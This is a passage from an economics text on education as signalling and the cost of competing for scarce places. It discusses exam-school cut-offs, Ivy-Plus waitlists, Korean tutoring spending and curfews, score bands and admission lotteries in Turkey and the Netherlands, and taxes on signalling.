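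The strength of a signalling effect also depends on how many people get the certificate. Caplan's hacker could make one person richer with a fake Harvard diploma. If he gave one to everybody, employers would stop paying extra for it, and an experiment on a single applicant would not show that.

Researchers can still measure the effect of a particular change. A government considering raising the school-leaving age needs to know how much more productive the extra year would make pupils who would otherwise have left. The Norwegian figure of about 5.5 per cent is a direct estimate of that gain, and the government can compare it with the cost of the year without deciding what share of all education is signalling.

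## What the competition for school places costs and yields

Researchers can find out what a place at a selective school is worth by comparing pupils who just got in with pupils who just missed, much as Clark and Martorell did with the high school diploma.

In a contest, the value of a place to the applicant who only just gets in determines the cut-off score. Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off therefore measures the gain that drives the competition, provided that families judge that gain correctly.

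Some pupils who score above the cut-off choose another school, and some who score below it get in later. Suppose passing raises the share who attend from 10 to 60 per cent and the average score on a later test by 1 point. Only half the pupils changed schools because of the cut-off, so attending must have raised their scores by about 2 points on average.

### From exam schools to elite universities

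Boston and New York run heavily oversubscribed public schools that admit pupils by examination. In *The Elite Illusion*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak (2014) compared applicants on either side of these schools' cut-offs. Those who got in had much higher-scoring classmates, but they did little better in later tests and did not attend noticeably better colleges. Gains were also small for the ablest applicants near a cut-off and for pupils who had cleared it comfortably. Minority applicants in Boston did modestly better in English, and a small group who applied for ninth grade seemed to do better on the SAT. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues concluded that improved learning did not appear to justify the intense competition for places.

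Parents partly judge a school by its pupils' results. An exam school's results would be excellent even if it taught no better than other schools, because it chooses pupils who do well in exams. Parents may also want things that tests don't measure, such as a quieter classroom, so choosing an exam school is not necessarily a mistake.

Elite universities in China seem to benefit their students more. Admission depends on a single national exam, and the government sets the cutoff score for the top tier of universities, which takes about one in twenty candidates. Jia and Li (2021), in *Just Above the Exam Cutoff Score*, surveyed graduates and found that those who had scored just above the cutoff were more likely to have attended an elite university, and earned more in their first jobs, than those who had scored just below it. First-job pay is weak evidence of earnings over a whole career, though,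 especially if employers correct their early guesses about workers as quickly as Lange found.

The most selective American colleges have no fixed cut-off. Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, therefore studied applicants on the waiting lists of twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges: the eight in the Ivy League, plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. A college might take one waitlisted applicant over another because its orchestra needs an oboist, and that need should not affect what either later earns. But it might also take the more promising applicant, which would bias the comparison.

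They checked what the other Ivy-Plus colleges had decided about the same applicants. If the applicants admitted from one college's waiting list were more promising than those left on it, the other colleges should have admitted them more often too. The others had not, which suggests that the choice from the waiting list was close to random. The check works only if different colleges recognise the same kind of promise.

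Attending an Ivy-Plus college instead of an average leading state university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1 per cent of earners by 50 per cent. It also nearly doubled the chance of going to an elite graduate school and almost tripled the chance of working at a prestigious firm. Among all Ivy-Plus applicants, 11.4 per cent reach the top 1 per cent, according to a summary of the 2023 version of the study by Chetty and colleagues.

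Chetty and colleagues counted a firm as prestigious if it employed unusually many Ivy-Plus graduates without paying exceptionally well. This definition partly builds in a link between these firms and these colleges, so the result for prestigious firms should be interpreted with some care. However, the top of the list closely matches outside rankings of hospitals and research institutions.

### Little extra learning, much better access

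Earlier American studies found that attending a more selective college made little difference to earnings. Chetty and colleagues also found little effect on average. Admission from the waiting list had only a small and statistically insignificant effect on students' average earnings rank and on their chance of reaching the top quarter of earners.

Both findings can be true. Suppose 12 out of 100 students would reach the top 1 per cent after a state university, and 18 after an Ivy-Plus college. If the extra six would otherwise have been at the 95th percentile, each moves up about four percentiles. The average rank of all 100 students rises by only 0.24 of a percentile, which a researcher could easily miss.

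The six also need not have learned more. A consulting firm with 20 jobs to fill might do equally well hiring any of 500 graduates, but interviewing them all would be expensive. If it visits only two colleges, students there have a far better chance of a job than equally able students elsewhere. The firm may believe that those colleges have the best students, which would make a college's name a signal. Or it may just need a way to shorten the list, as in Spence's case of equally productive workers competing for a few good jobs.

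Much of the gain must be a loss to someone else. Only 1 per cent of earners can be in the top 1 per cent, so a student who gets there because of her college displaces another person. Society might still benefit if she does the job better than that person would have, but the waitlist comparison cannot show whether she does.

The name of an American exam school appears to help its students less than the name of a college helps its graduates. One possible reason is that colleges can see applicants' test scores, so they have less need to judge them by their school. Employers seldom see graduates' scores and have to rely more on the name of the college. If that is right, a college's name should matter less when employers get another measure of what graduates can do.

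### A second measure of skill

Suppose graduates have an average skill of 60 at one college and 50 at another, and employers see only the college's name, so they pay each graduate the college's average. Two graduates who each have a skill of 55 will earn 60 and 50. Now suppose every graduate takes an exit exam, and employers give the result and the name equal weight. If the exam measures these two correctly, they will earn 57.5 and 52.5. The exam halves the advantage of the better-known college. It also gives an able graduate of either college higher pay than her weaker classmates, who would earn the same as her if employers saw only the name.

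MacLeod, Riehl, Saavedra and Urquiola tested this prediction in *The Big Sort* (2017), using Colombian colleges. They measured a college's reputation by the average admission score of its graduates. Colombia introduced exit exams for different fields at different times, so they could compare fields that had one with fields that did not yet. Where graduates could show an exam result, their pay depended less on the college's reputation and more on their own ability.

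This is better evidence of signalling than the cut-off studies provide, because the exam changed what employers knew about graduates without changing where they had studied. Students might have worked harder because of the exam, but that would not obviously reduce the value of a college's name. But the name was more than a signal of individual skill. Graduates of colleges with better reputations also had faster pay growth, whereas a signal should lose value as employers learn who is good at the job. Those colleges may have taught more, or given their students more useful contacts.

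### What wins a place

A costly contest is easier to defend if it selects the people who will make the best use of the places. In the American data it only partly does so. SAT scores and academic ratings predicted later success well. Among Ivy-Plus applicants, those with high academic ratings were 3.6 percentage points more likely than the rest to reach the top 1 per cent and 7.3 points more likely to work at a prestigious firm.

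But in the 2023 version, Chetty and colleagues report that applicants from the richest 1 per cent of families were 55 per cent more likely to get in than middle-class applicants with the same scores. Preference for the children of former students accounted for 46 per cent of this advantage, and the recruitment of athletes for 24 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent came from better ratings for qualities such as leadership and for extracurricular activities. None of these three factors predicted greater success after allowing for the benefit of attending a better college, and some predicted less.

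The ratings for activities matter most here, because families can spend money to improve them. Applicants from non-religious private schools were twice as likely to get in as applicants with the same scores and family income from state schools in affluent neighbourhoods. Their academic ratings were no higher, but their non-academic ratings were much higher. Colleges may have their own reasons for wanting a good debating team, but the activity ratings seem to give little indication of who will reach the top after college, even though a year of activities may cost a family as much as a year of study.

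The leading state universities in the same study admitted rich and poor applicants with equal scores at almost identical rates.

### The bill in South Korea

South Korea has the most detailed official figures on what families pay to prepare their children. Most of the money goes to private academies, called hagwons, and tutors. Families spent 27.5 trillion won (roughly 19 billion US dollars) in 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Last Year, Private Education Costs Totaled 27.5 Trillion Won* (2026). About three quarters of school pupils received private education, and their families spent an average of 604,000 won (a little over 400 dollars) a month per pupil. The average across all pupils was 458,000 won.

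These figures include some spending unrelated to competition for places. According to Statistics Korea's release on the 2024 survey, they cover music, art and sport as well as academic subjects. They exclude after-school classes run by schools, textbooks for the public education broadcaster's courses, and tutoring for preschool children. The government will survey preschool tutoring every year from 2027, Kim Yong-jae (2026) reported in the *Herald Business*.

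South Korea's total spending on private education was 5.7 per cent lower in 2025 than the year before. This was the first fall since 2020, when the pandemic restricted the academies, and it followed four years of record spending. Spending per pupil fell by 3.5 per cent, so about two fifths of the drop came from having fewer pupils. The education ministry attributed part of the fall to its after-school programmes and broadcast lessons. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations replied that families had run out of money, according to The Financial News' *Ministry says "private education spending has begun to fall"* (2026).

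Participation fell by 5.3 percentage points among the poorest households and 2.6 among the richest. This fits the federation's explanation, but free classes at school would also appeal most to poorer families, so the figures don't show which explanation is right. The fall may not last. The Korea Daily's *Private Education Costs* (2026) reported that November that households with unmarried children were spending 7.1 per cent more on private education, although their disposable income had fallen by 2.9 per cent.

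Rich families spend more on tutoring, but poor families spend a larger share of their income on it. The Financial News' *Households Earning 8 Million Won a Month Spend 662,000 Won* (2026) reported that in 2025, households earning at least 8 million won a month spent 662,000 won per pupil, while those earning less than 3 million spent 192,000. In older survey data that follow families over many years, the poorest fifth spent 8.4 per cent of their income on private education for each child, and the richest fifth spent 5.1 per cent.

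Few other countries collect figures like these, so hours are easier to compare than money. According to the Korea Labor Institute's article *The High Cost and Burden of Korean Education and the Potential of AI* (2026), South Korean students spend 3.6 hours a week in private lessons, compared with an average of 0.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The official Korean survey gives 7.1 hours, but it covers all school ages and includes piano and taekwondo lessons.

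### Whether one family's spending raises another's

In a survey that the newspaper Edaily reported in December 2026, more than eight in ten Seoul parents who pay for tutoring said they found the cost stressful, but fewer than 5 per cent intended to cut it. An arms race could explain this, since a family that cuts back alone loses ground, but parents may also simply think the lessons are good for their children.

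To find out whether families respond to one another, a researcher needs a change that affects some families directly and can affect the others only through them. Showing that neighbours spend similar amounts is not enough, because they may all have similar jobs or have heard about the same new exam.

Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024), in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, studied the curfews that South Korean provinces imposed on hagwons. All provinces made hagwons close by midnight, but between 2009 and 2015 some moved the curfew to 10 or 11 p.m. Only about 15 per cent of students were still in class at 10 p.m., and they came mostly from better-off families. A 10 p.m. curfew cut tutoring spending by roughly 9 to 14 per cent among the 15 per cent of families with the highest incomes. Kim and colleagues then looked at families with below-average incomes or little education,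 whose children had mostly gone home by 10 p.m.

When the richest families cut their spending on tutoring by 10 per cent, poorer families cut theirs too, from about 6 per cent of their household budget to about 5.5 per cent, a fall of around 8 per cent. Before the curfews changed, spending had followed the same trend in the provinces that later changed them and those that did not.

The size of the response is reason for some doubt, and the estimate is fragile. Provinces tended to change their curfews at about the same time, which makes it hard to separate the curfews' effect from that of other national changes in the same year. When Kim and colleagues allowed for differences between years, the estimate stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to rule out zero. Hagwons might also have changed their prices or timetables because of the curfew, and poorer families might have responded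 to that instead of to richer families' behaviour. The study, the only one of its kind discussed here, is suggestive evidence of a spillover but does not establish its size.

### From tutoring to birth rates

If other people's spending forces parents to spend more on each child, they may decide to have fewer children. Kim and colleagues built a model to estimate how many fewer. Parents in the model get satisfaction from their children equal to

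φ(n) × log(h − χH),

where n is the number of children, φ(n) rises with that number, h is what each child will be able to earn, and H is the average of h among the top 15 per cent of other children. The number χ measures how much parents care about the comparison. They set it at 0.078, mainly so that the model would reproduce the spillover they had estimated from the curfews.

In the model, the comparison puts the most pressure to keep up on poor families, whose children are likely to earn little. If H is 5, the comparison takes 0.39 off each child's h. This makes a small improvement in h worth 64 per cent more to the parents of a child with an h of 1, but only 8 per cent more to the parents of a child with an h of 5.

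Without the comparison, the average family would have 2.45 children instead of 1.92, an increase of 28 per cent. The poorest fifth would spend 5 per cent of their income on each child's education instead of 13.6 per cent, and almost none would remain childless, compared with about 5 per cent in the baseline. These figures describe women born in the early 1970s, who had about 1.9 children each, and do not explain the drop in the country's fertility rate to 0.78 by 2022.

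A government could respond to the spillover by taxing private education and paying parents for each child. In the model, the best combination for parents alive when the policy begins is a tax of about 22 per cent and a payment of about 61 dollars a month per child. Families would have 11 per cent more children and spend 39 per cent less on educating each one. Those parents would benefit as much as if their lifetime consumption rose by 1.2 per cent.

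Later generations would be worse off on average because children would get fewer private lessons, which the model assumes make them more productive. Kim and colleagues point out that this loss would disappear if the lessons only improved exam technique. Their case for the tax is therefore stronger if tutoring is mostly a signal than if it raises productivity, as their model assumes.

### Status, scarce places or learning

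The curfew study shows, at most, that families compete, but not why. Kim and colleagues assumed that parents care how their children compare with others, and they say they cannot tell whether the deeper cause is a shortage of college places.

To see how much this matters, they built a second version in which parents care only about getting their children into college, which becomes harder the more other children learn. It also fits the Korean data well, but it gives different results for the tax.

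| | Parents care about relative standing | Parents care about a college place |
|---|---|---|
| Change in number of children after a 20% tax | +4.8% | −1.0% |
| Share of income spent on each child's education, before and after that tax | 11.0% to 7.4% | 9.6% to 7.9% |
| Best tax for the current generation | 21.6% | 36.3% |

A tax reduces the competition but also makes each child's education more expensive, and in the second version these two effects on family size roughly cancel out. Neither version quite fits South Korea, where almost 70 per cent of young people go to college. The places in short supply are at the best universities, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that modelling that competition would require colleges of different quality.

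Scarce places do seem to matter. In 2024, tutoring spending per pupil outside the Seoul area rose by 14.9 per cent. Officials linked this to a planned increase in medical school places, many of them for local applicants, according to Asia News Network's *Private education spending hits record high in South Korea*. More places can raise spending because more people think they have a chance. In the contest example, total spending more than doubled when a school went from admitting a tenth of applicants to admitting a quarter. Some of the Korean increase may also have come from ambitious families moving to the provinces to qualify for the local places.

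In the United States, competition for places may take up parents' time as well as their money. Garey and Valerie Ramey's *The Rug Rat Race* (2010) found that American parents began spending much more time on their children in the mid-1990s. The increase was largest among parents with college degrees, even though their time had become more valuable at work. The Rameys argued that these parents were preparing their children for fiercer competition to get into college. They found no comparable rise in Canada, where admission to good universities is less competitive. However, two countries can differ in many other ways, and time with a parent may be worth having whether or not it helps a child get into college.

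Other evidence points towards status. Permanent employees in South Korea spend a larger share of their budgets on tutoring than people in less secure jobs. Researchers at the Korea Labor Institute linked this to a fear of losing social status, the newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported in September 2026. But permanent employees also have steadier incomes, which makes it easier to commit to monthly fees.

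Learning could also produce a spillover, even if no one cared about rank or competed for a place. If half the class has already covered the next chapter at a hagwon, the teacher may go through it quickly, and the other pupils will need private lessons to keep up. When a curfew stops the hagwon pupils from getting so far ahead, the others need fewer lessons. South Korean pupils score well above the OECD average in mathematics, reading and science, though tutoring may not be the reason.

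Signalling is a fourth possibility, and evidence from the curfews cannot distinguish it from the others. The curfews changed how much preparation families bought, but universities still saw exam results and employers still saw the names on degrees. The Colombian exit exam changed what employers could see, so it provides better evidence about signalling than a much larger body of data on tutoring spending.

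## Changing how places are awarded

Korean families pay for tutoring partly because one more mark can put a child ahead of other applicants. Making the exam harder or easier would not change that, since applicants would still spend the same share of the reward's value competing for it, but reporting scores less precisely might. Since 2018, South Korea has reported the English paper of its university entrance exam in broad grades, so everyone who scores between 90 and 100 gets the same grade. Officials wanted to stop pupils competing for an extra point or two. In a mock exam that Krishna and colleagues mention, 23 per cent of candidates reached the top grade. Under the old rules, only the 4.64 per cent with full marks would have done so.

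The change covered only one subject. Universities could still rank the 23 per cent by their marks in other papers, so families had a reason to move their tutoring to those subjects. Total spending on private education rose to record levels, although it might have risen faster without the reform.

A reform that helps some applicants at the expense of others is also likely to meet resistance. In the final version of their paper (2026), Krishna and colleagues therefore ask when bands can make every applicant better off.

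### How a band works

In their model, everyone in a band gets the same score, and a lottery assigns its members the places the band would have filled anyway.

Suppose again that abilities and places both range evenly from 0 to 1, and that a score of t costs a student t/θ. With exact scores, a student of ability θ gets a place worth θ and spends half its value to win it. Now suppose the upper half of students form one band. Their places are worth 0.75 on average. Nobody in the band gains by outscoring the others, so they all stop at the lowest score, T, that gets them in. A student with θ = 0.5 must be indifferent between joining the band and staying just below it, where she keeps 0.25:

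0.75 − T/0.5 = 0.25, which gives T = 0.25.

A student at the bottom of the band used to need only 0.125. She now works harder, but gets a better place on average. The ablest student used to need 0.5 and now works half as hard. A student with θ = 0.8 used to keep 0.4, and now spends 0.31 to enter a draw worth 0.75, which leaves her with 0.44.

The most able student gives up the most, because she exchanges a place worth 1 for one worth 0.75 on average. In this example she breaks even, since her net benefit is 0.5 both before (1 − 0.5) and after (0.75 − 0.25). Krishna and colleagues proved that a single band leaves nobody worse off if and only if its top member is no worse off.

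This follows from comparing each student's payoff multiplied by her ability under the two systems. With exact scores, this product rises slowly at the bottom of the band and faster towards the top, because abler students get better places. With the band, it rises at a steady rate, because everyone has the same expected place. The product starts at the same level in both cases, so if the top student is better off with the band, so is everyone else in it except the student at the very bottom, whose payoff is unchanged. Students above the band also gain if its top member does. They have to score enough to stop her from copying them, and they can do this with lower scores when she is better off where she is.

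The top member does not lose if

average place among the band's students ≥ average place across the band's range of abilities.

The left side gives each student equal weight, while the right side gives each ability level equal weight, however many students have it. The two sides are equal when abilities are evenly spread. In the table, the spread of abilities varies within the upper half, but a student of ability θ would still get a place worth θ under exact scores.

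| Students in the band | Average place | Score needed | Ablest student keeps (0.5 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters are below θ = 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Evenly spread | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Three quarters are above θ = 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

When most students are near the top of the band, most of the band's places are good ones, so the ablest student loses less by entering the draw. An authority that doesn't know what the places are worth can use a stricter test. At every ability level in the band, the share of the band's students below that level must be no larger than the share of the band's ability range below it.

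"Better off" here refers to what a student can expect when she knows her score but not yet her college. If a single band covers everyone, all places go by lottery and nobody prepares. A student with θ = 0.8 then expects a place worth 0.5, more than the 0.4 she kept in the contest, but she has a 40 per cent chance of drawing a place worth less than 0.4. Across all students, a quarter end up with less than the contest would have left them, although before the draw none of them expected to be worse off.

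### The lowest 63 per cent in Turkey

Krishna and colleagues applied the model to Turkey, where a national exam decides university entry and candidates can retake it every year. They inferred what places are worth from who retook the exam. Even candidates with nearly perfect scores retook it, which makes sense only if the value of a place rises steeply at the very top. They inferred the cost of raising a score from pupils' choices between ordinary, private and selective schools, with or without preparatory courses. They then combined these estimates with the scores to infer the distribution of ability.

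They concentrated on the policy that helps the least able applicants most without hurting anyone. It puts roughly the lowest 63 per cent of scores into one band. A score of zero is enough to get into the band, so its members stop preparing. Applicants' estimated utility rises by about 32 per cent on average, and by 83 per cent among those in the band. Nothing changes for the students above it. A smaller band, of about 52 per cent, passes the stricter test and would help whatever the places were worth.

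This would not ease the contest for the best universities, where competition causes the most concern. According to the estimates, adding another band higher up would hurt some of the ablest candidates in it. The calculation also assumes that the burden of preparation outweighs any benefit from learning. If preparation taught something useful, giving most candidates no exam-related reason to study would be a loss. This objection is serious because Reyes and colleagues found that higher stakes in Brazil improved skills that predicted success at university.

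An earlier version of the paper, by Olszewski and Siegel, found that, for every American measure it examined, including entrance tests and school grades, coarser grading could benefit everyone. This evidence is weaker than the Turkish estimates because that version assumed that the spread of grades matched the spread of ability, but examiners choose how widely to spread grades.

Krishna and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the Turkish policy in a laboratory with 602 people. Participants had an assigned ability and bought "virtual study materials" to reach the admission score for a college, once with exact scores and once with a band at the bottom. The band raised total welfare by 18.9 per cent, close to the predicted 20 per cent. Low-ability participants gained over 70 per cent, slightly more than predicted.

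The others should have been unaffected but lost 1.7 per cent. Some participants just above the band bought nothing and entered the lottery instead of paying for a guaranteed place. They could have repeated their earlier choice, so Krishna and colleagues suggest that they may have liked the lottery. The experiment supports the theory's account of how people respond to known admission scores. But because participants did not compete with one another, the experiment does not show that real competition would produce those scores.

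### A lottery for everyone who is good enough

In 2007 the psychologist Barry Schwartz proposed that selective American colleges choose by lottery among all applicants who are "good enough". An applicant to Yale would still have to work hard, but she would not have to be the best.

Take the school with places for half its applicants, each worth 1. If it draws lots among everyone who reaches a pass mark M, nobody gains by scoring higher, so every entrant scores exactly M. Suppose everyone above ability a enters. Each then has a chance of 0.5/(1 − a), and the weakest entrant must find that chance just worth her effort:

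0.5/(1 − a) = M/a, which gives a = M/(0.5 + M).

The chance of a place is then 0.5 + M.

| Pass mark | Applicants who enter | Chance of a place | Spending per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 60% | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 71% | 70% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 63% | 80% | 0.29 |
| 0.5 (the contest) | 50% | 100% | 0.35 |

Even a pass mark of 0.1, a fifth of the contest's cut-off, brings back half of the spending that a pure lottery would save. Strong applicants stop studying early, but weaker ones who would have given up in the contest now study because they have a chance. With a pass mark of 0.2, someone with θ = 0.3 spends 0.67 for a 70 per cent chance of a place, whereas in the contest she would have spent nothing. Some of this effort is useful if the mark reflects what the course requires, but it is wasted if the school sets the mark only to shorten the queue.

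A lottery can do better than a contest even when preparation is useful. *College assignment as a large contest* (Bodoh-Creed and Hickman, 2018) models students who compete by acquiring skills that remain productive after college. In that model, a lottery would still produce higher total student welfare. Students would have some reason to acquire skills because they are useful later, but no reason to acquire more just to overtake one another. Krishna and colleagues add that several bands, each with its own lottery, may be better for everyone than a single lottery.

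A working-paper version of *College assignment as a large contest* put the cost of competition at $91,795 per student in the present value of lifetime earnings. The comparison is with a planner who can see every student's ability and match them to colleges accordingly. A lottery could save only part of that amount, because it would not match students by ability. Bodoh-Creed and Hickman (2015) emphasised that competition is necessary for good matching, despite its large costs.

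### Dutch medical schools

The Netherlands has used both lotteries and selection to fill places in medicine. For years it ran a national lottery in which applicants with higher school grades had better odds. According to *The effect of curriculum sample selection for medical school*, the law sorted applicants into four grade categories, and those averaging at least 8 out of 10 got in automatically. *How Different Medical School Selection Processes Call upon Different Personality Characteristics* reports that this top category made up the top 5 per cent of pre-university graduates and about 15 per cent of medical applicants. A pupil just below 8 therefore had a strong reason to work for a slightly higher average, while a pupil already well above 8 had no such reason.

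From 2000, medical schools could choose up to half of their students themselves, using criteria other than school grades. The national lottery ended for students entering in 2017. In between, selected students and lottery entrants sat in the same classes, so researchers could compare them.

Selection seems to have helped a little. In Rotterdam, *Selected medical students achieve better* found that selected students earned higher grades in their first five hospital placements and were half as likely to drop out. But *Non-cognitive selected students do not outperform lottery-admitted students* found that students chosen for personal qualities did no better than lottery entrants before their hospital training. A thesis report, *Effects of medical school selection on student motivation*, concluded that the gains from selection were small, possibly because nearly all Dutch medical students do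 well.

These comparisons may even make selection look better than it is, because people who volunteer for a demanding procedure may be more motivated. In the sample for *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students*, 366 of the 634 lottery entrants had never tried selection. But all lottery entrants already had a demanding school diploma, and those with better grades had better odds, so the results don't show what would happen if a university drew lots among applicants of very different ability. They also provide little evidence of how hard pupils worked at school, because the researchers followed students after admission.

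When selection replaced the lottery completely, applicants had new things to prepare for. Erasmus Magazine's *Indirect discrimination?* reports that the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam asks what makes a candidate stand out, and counts playing the violin well but not delivering pizzas. Marieke Schuurmans, a vice dean in Groningen, told the magazine that parents were paying for expensive courses to prepare their children for selection tests. A national study cited in *Selection tools and student diversity in health professions education* found that inequality in admission chances also grew after the lottery ended. Women, applicants from the ethnic majority and those from better-off families were more likely to get in.

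Groningen returned to a lottery in 2025, this time with equal odds for everyone who has the right diploma. The University of Amsterdam and Radboud University in Nijmegen now use lotteries too, and Utrecht fills 80 per cent of its places by lot. The other four medical schools still select their students.

The strongest objection to the old lottery was that chance felt unfair, because a weaker student could take a place and drop out while a better one never got the opportunity. *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions* gives this perceived unfairness as one reason for the move to selection. Delta's *House* reported that when the Dutch parliament debated bringing lotteries back, it wanted to let programmes admit the best candidates, reject the weakest and draw lots among the rest. This protects outstanding candidates from bad luck, but it also gives applicants two thresholds to compete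 over, one for entering the lottery and one for guaranteed admission. Programmes that weight their lotteries must use at least two criteria, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Dijkgraaf has his doubts, but presses ahead with lottery bill*, so applicants may have to prepare for more than their school exams.

Lotteries can also lead employers to look for other signals. If a university admits by lot, employers can infer less from its name about how able its students were at eighteen, so they may give more weight to university grades or set their own tests. Students would then compete later, which could still be an improvement if the later tests measured useful skills, as the central bank's exam in Colombia seems to have done, but not if students moved their spending from exam coaching to unpaid internships.

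### More places

Expanding a popular course costs money, though it seems the simplest way to reduce competition for places. The Netherlands will raise its medical student intake from 2,984 to 3,050 in 2027, although its advisory body recommended 3,330 (Nieuws.nl, *Meer geneeskundestudenten vanaf 2027, maar minder dan advies*, 2026). The government refused to add any dentistry places because they were "very costly" (Dagblad010, *Volgend jaar meer geneeskundestudenten, maar minder dan geraamd*, 2026).

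Extra places at one stage can also lengthen the queue at the next. Medical students need hospital placements to qualify, and Rotterdam does not have enough of them. It allots starting dates by lottery, and some students wait more than a year. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Rotterdam medical students offer cash to jump training queues* that students have offered one another as much as €2,000 for an earlier date. Belleman (2026) found in *Ook in andere steden lange wachttijden voor coschappen geneeskunde* that Maastricht has no waiting time and Groningen's averages five months. Admitting more students in Rotterdam without adding placements would make the wait longer.

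Expanding a lower-ranked school can also shift competition to the school above it. In the earlier example, the top school has places for a quarter of applicants, each worth 1, and the second school has places for another quarter, each worth 0.6. If the second school doubles its intake and its places keep their value, both cut-offs fall. But if those places were valuable partly because few people had them, their value may drop, say to 0.4, which widens the gap between the schools from 0.4 to 0.6.

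| | Second school's cut-off | Top school's cut-off | Extra points needed for the top school | Spending per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| After, places still worth 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| After, places worth 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

In the second row, spending stays the same because more people compete, but applicants still benefit from the expansion because more of them get a place. In the third row, the gap between the schools has widened, and students need 50% more points to move from the second school to the top one. A similar gap may explain why competition remains fierce in South Korea, where most young people already go to college. In the United States, Bound, Hershbein and Long found in *Playing the Admissions Game* that competition had increased most among higher-ability students.

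### Smaller differences between schools

A government could also make schools more alike. In the example, suppose it moved money from the top school to the second until a place at either was worth 0.8. In Krishna and colleagues' model, this is equivalent to putting both schools' applicants into one band. There would be a single cut-off of 0.4, and spending per applicant would fall only from 0.29 to 0.28, because the largest gap is between the second school and no place. Improving the alternative for applicants who missed both schools would reduce spending more. If that alternative were worth 0.3, spending would fall to 0.19, although somebody would have to pay for it.

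Evidence from Bergen, Norway, casts some doubt on the usual objection that able students need places where they can learn faster. When the city's upper secondary schools began admitting pupils by grades, those who lost places at the most popular schools did considerably worse. *School reform kept pupils with lower grades out*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports NHH economist Kjell Salvanes as saying that giving priority to the highest achievers does not necessarily produce a better overall result.

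However, equal budgets would not make schools equally attractive if parents choose a school because of who else attends. Boston's exam schools barely raised the test scores of pupils near the cut-off, yet families competed hard to get in. A lottery would mix the pupils, so it could reduce differences in who attends each school more directly than money could.

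## Taxing or restricting preparation

Score bands, lotteries and extra places all change what an applicant can win by preparing. A government can also tax preparation itself or forbid some of it. One advantage of a tax over a ban is that the government can return the money it collects, whereas a year spent on useless study is lost.

### A tax on the signal

Take Spence's two groups again, equal in size, with education that teaches nothing. Without a tax, able workers need at least 1 unit, which costs them 0.5 in effort. Now suppose the government charges 1 for each unit and shares the revenue equally among everyone, educated or not. A unit costs a Group I member 2 (1 in effort and 1 in tax) and a Group II member 1.5. Group I stays at zero if

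1 > 2 − 2y*, which means y* > 0.5.

Group II chooses y* if

2 − 1.5y* > 1, which means y* < 0.67.

The refund appears in neither line, because people receive it whatever they do. The lowest separating threshold has fallen from 1 to 0.5. An able worker now spends 0.25 on effort and pays 0.5 in tax. Half the population pays, so everyone gets back 0.25. Group I members keep 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, compared with 1 before. Group II members keep

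2 − 0.25 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.5,

the same as before. Employers can still tell the groups apart, but the effort spent on showing them the difference has halved.

| Tax per unit | Thresholds that separate | Effort per able worker | Tax per able worker | Group I keeps | Group II keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
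| 9 | 0.1 to 0.105 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.5 |

(The last four columns assume the lowest threshold in each range.)

A very high tax sharply narrows the range of thresholds that separate the groups, even though it seems to remove almost all the waste and keep all the information. At a tax of 9, a unit of education costs Group I 10 and Group II 9.5, so the difference in ability hardly affects the cost. If some people also enjoyed studying a little more than others, or had help paying, employers would start to mistake members of one group for the other.

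Able workers break even only because the groups are equal in size. If Group I is 80 per cent of the population, a tax of 1 leaves each able worker with 1.35 instead of 1.5, because most of the tax she pays goes to other people. Total income still rises, but she has a reason to vote against the tax.

A requirement that made each unit of education more tedious, adding 1 to its cost for everyone, would lower the threshold as much as the tax would, but it would raise no revenue. Able workers would spend 0.75 on effort and keep only 1.25. A tax can therefore reduce waste even when a harder exam does not. Frankel and Kartik found that making a signal harder need not change the share of the reward that people waste, but their calculation treats everything a person spends as lost.

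Spence discussed a tax on education in his Nobel lecture, published as *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (2002). According to Perri's *The More Abstract the Better?* (2013), Spence considered the case in which education is unproductive. Perri then asked what happens when it is productive.

### When the schooling is useful

Suppose a less able worker with y units of schooling produces 1 + y and an able one produces 2 + y. The schooling costs them y² and y²/2 respectively. If employers could see ability, the less able would get 0.5 units and the able 1. When employers see only schooling, the able have to get 1.5 units to deter the less able from copying them.

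A tax now reduces the excessive schooling of the able, but it also discourages schooling among the less able, who were getting the right amount. The table compares three tax rates, counting one worker of each kind. The loss is the gap between their total income, including the refunded tax, and what it would be if employers could see ability.

| Tax per unit | Less able get | Able get | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
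| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

In Perri's model, the best flat tax for these figures is one third, which removes only a third of the loss and leaves the able with too much schooling. A tax of 1 gives the able the right amount, but it stops the less able from getting any schooling and doubles the loss. Perri found that the best tax is lower when schooling adds more to output. The best rate therefore depends on how much of the return to education is signalling, which is disputed.

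A fixed charge could do better than a flat tax. Suppose schooling up to 0.5 units is untaxed, and anyone who gets more pays 0.75. A less able worker who copied the able by getting 1 unit would keep 2 + 1 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25, no more than she gets at 0.5. The able can therefore stop at 1 unit, and everyone gets the right amount. Miller credits Spence with showing in 1974 that an income tax whose rate varies with income can also remove the inefficiency of signalling. In either case, the government has to know a good deal about abilities and costs to set the charge or tax correctly.

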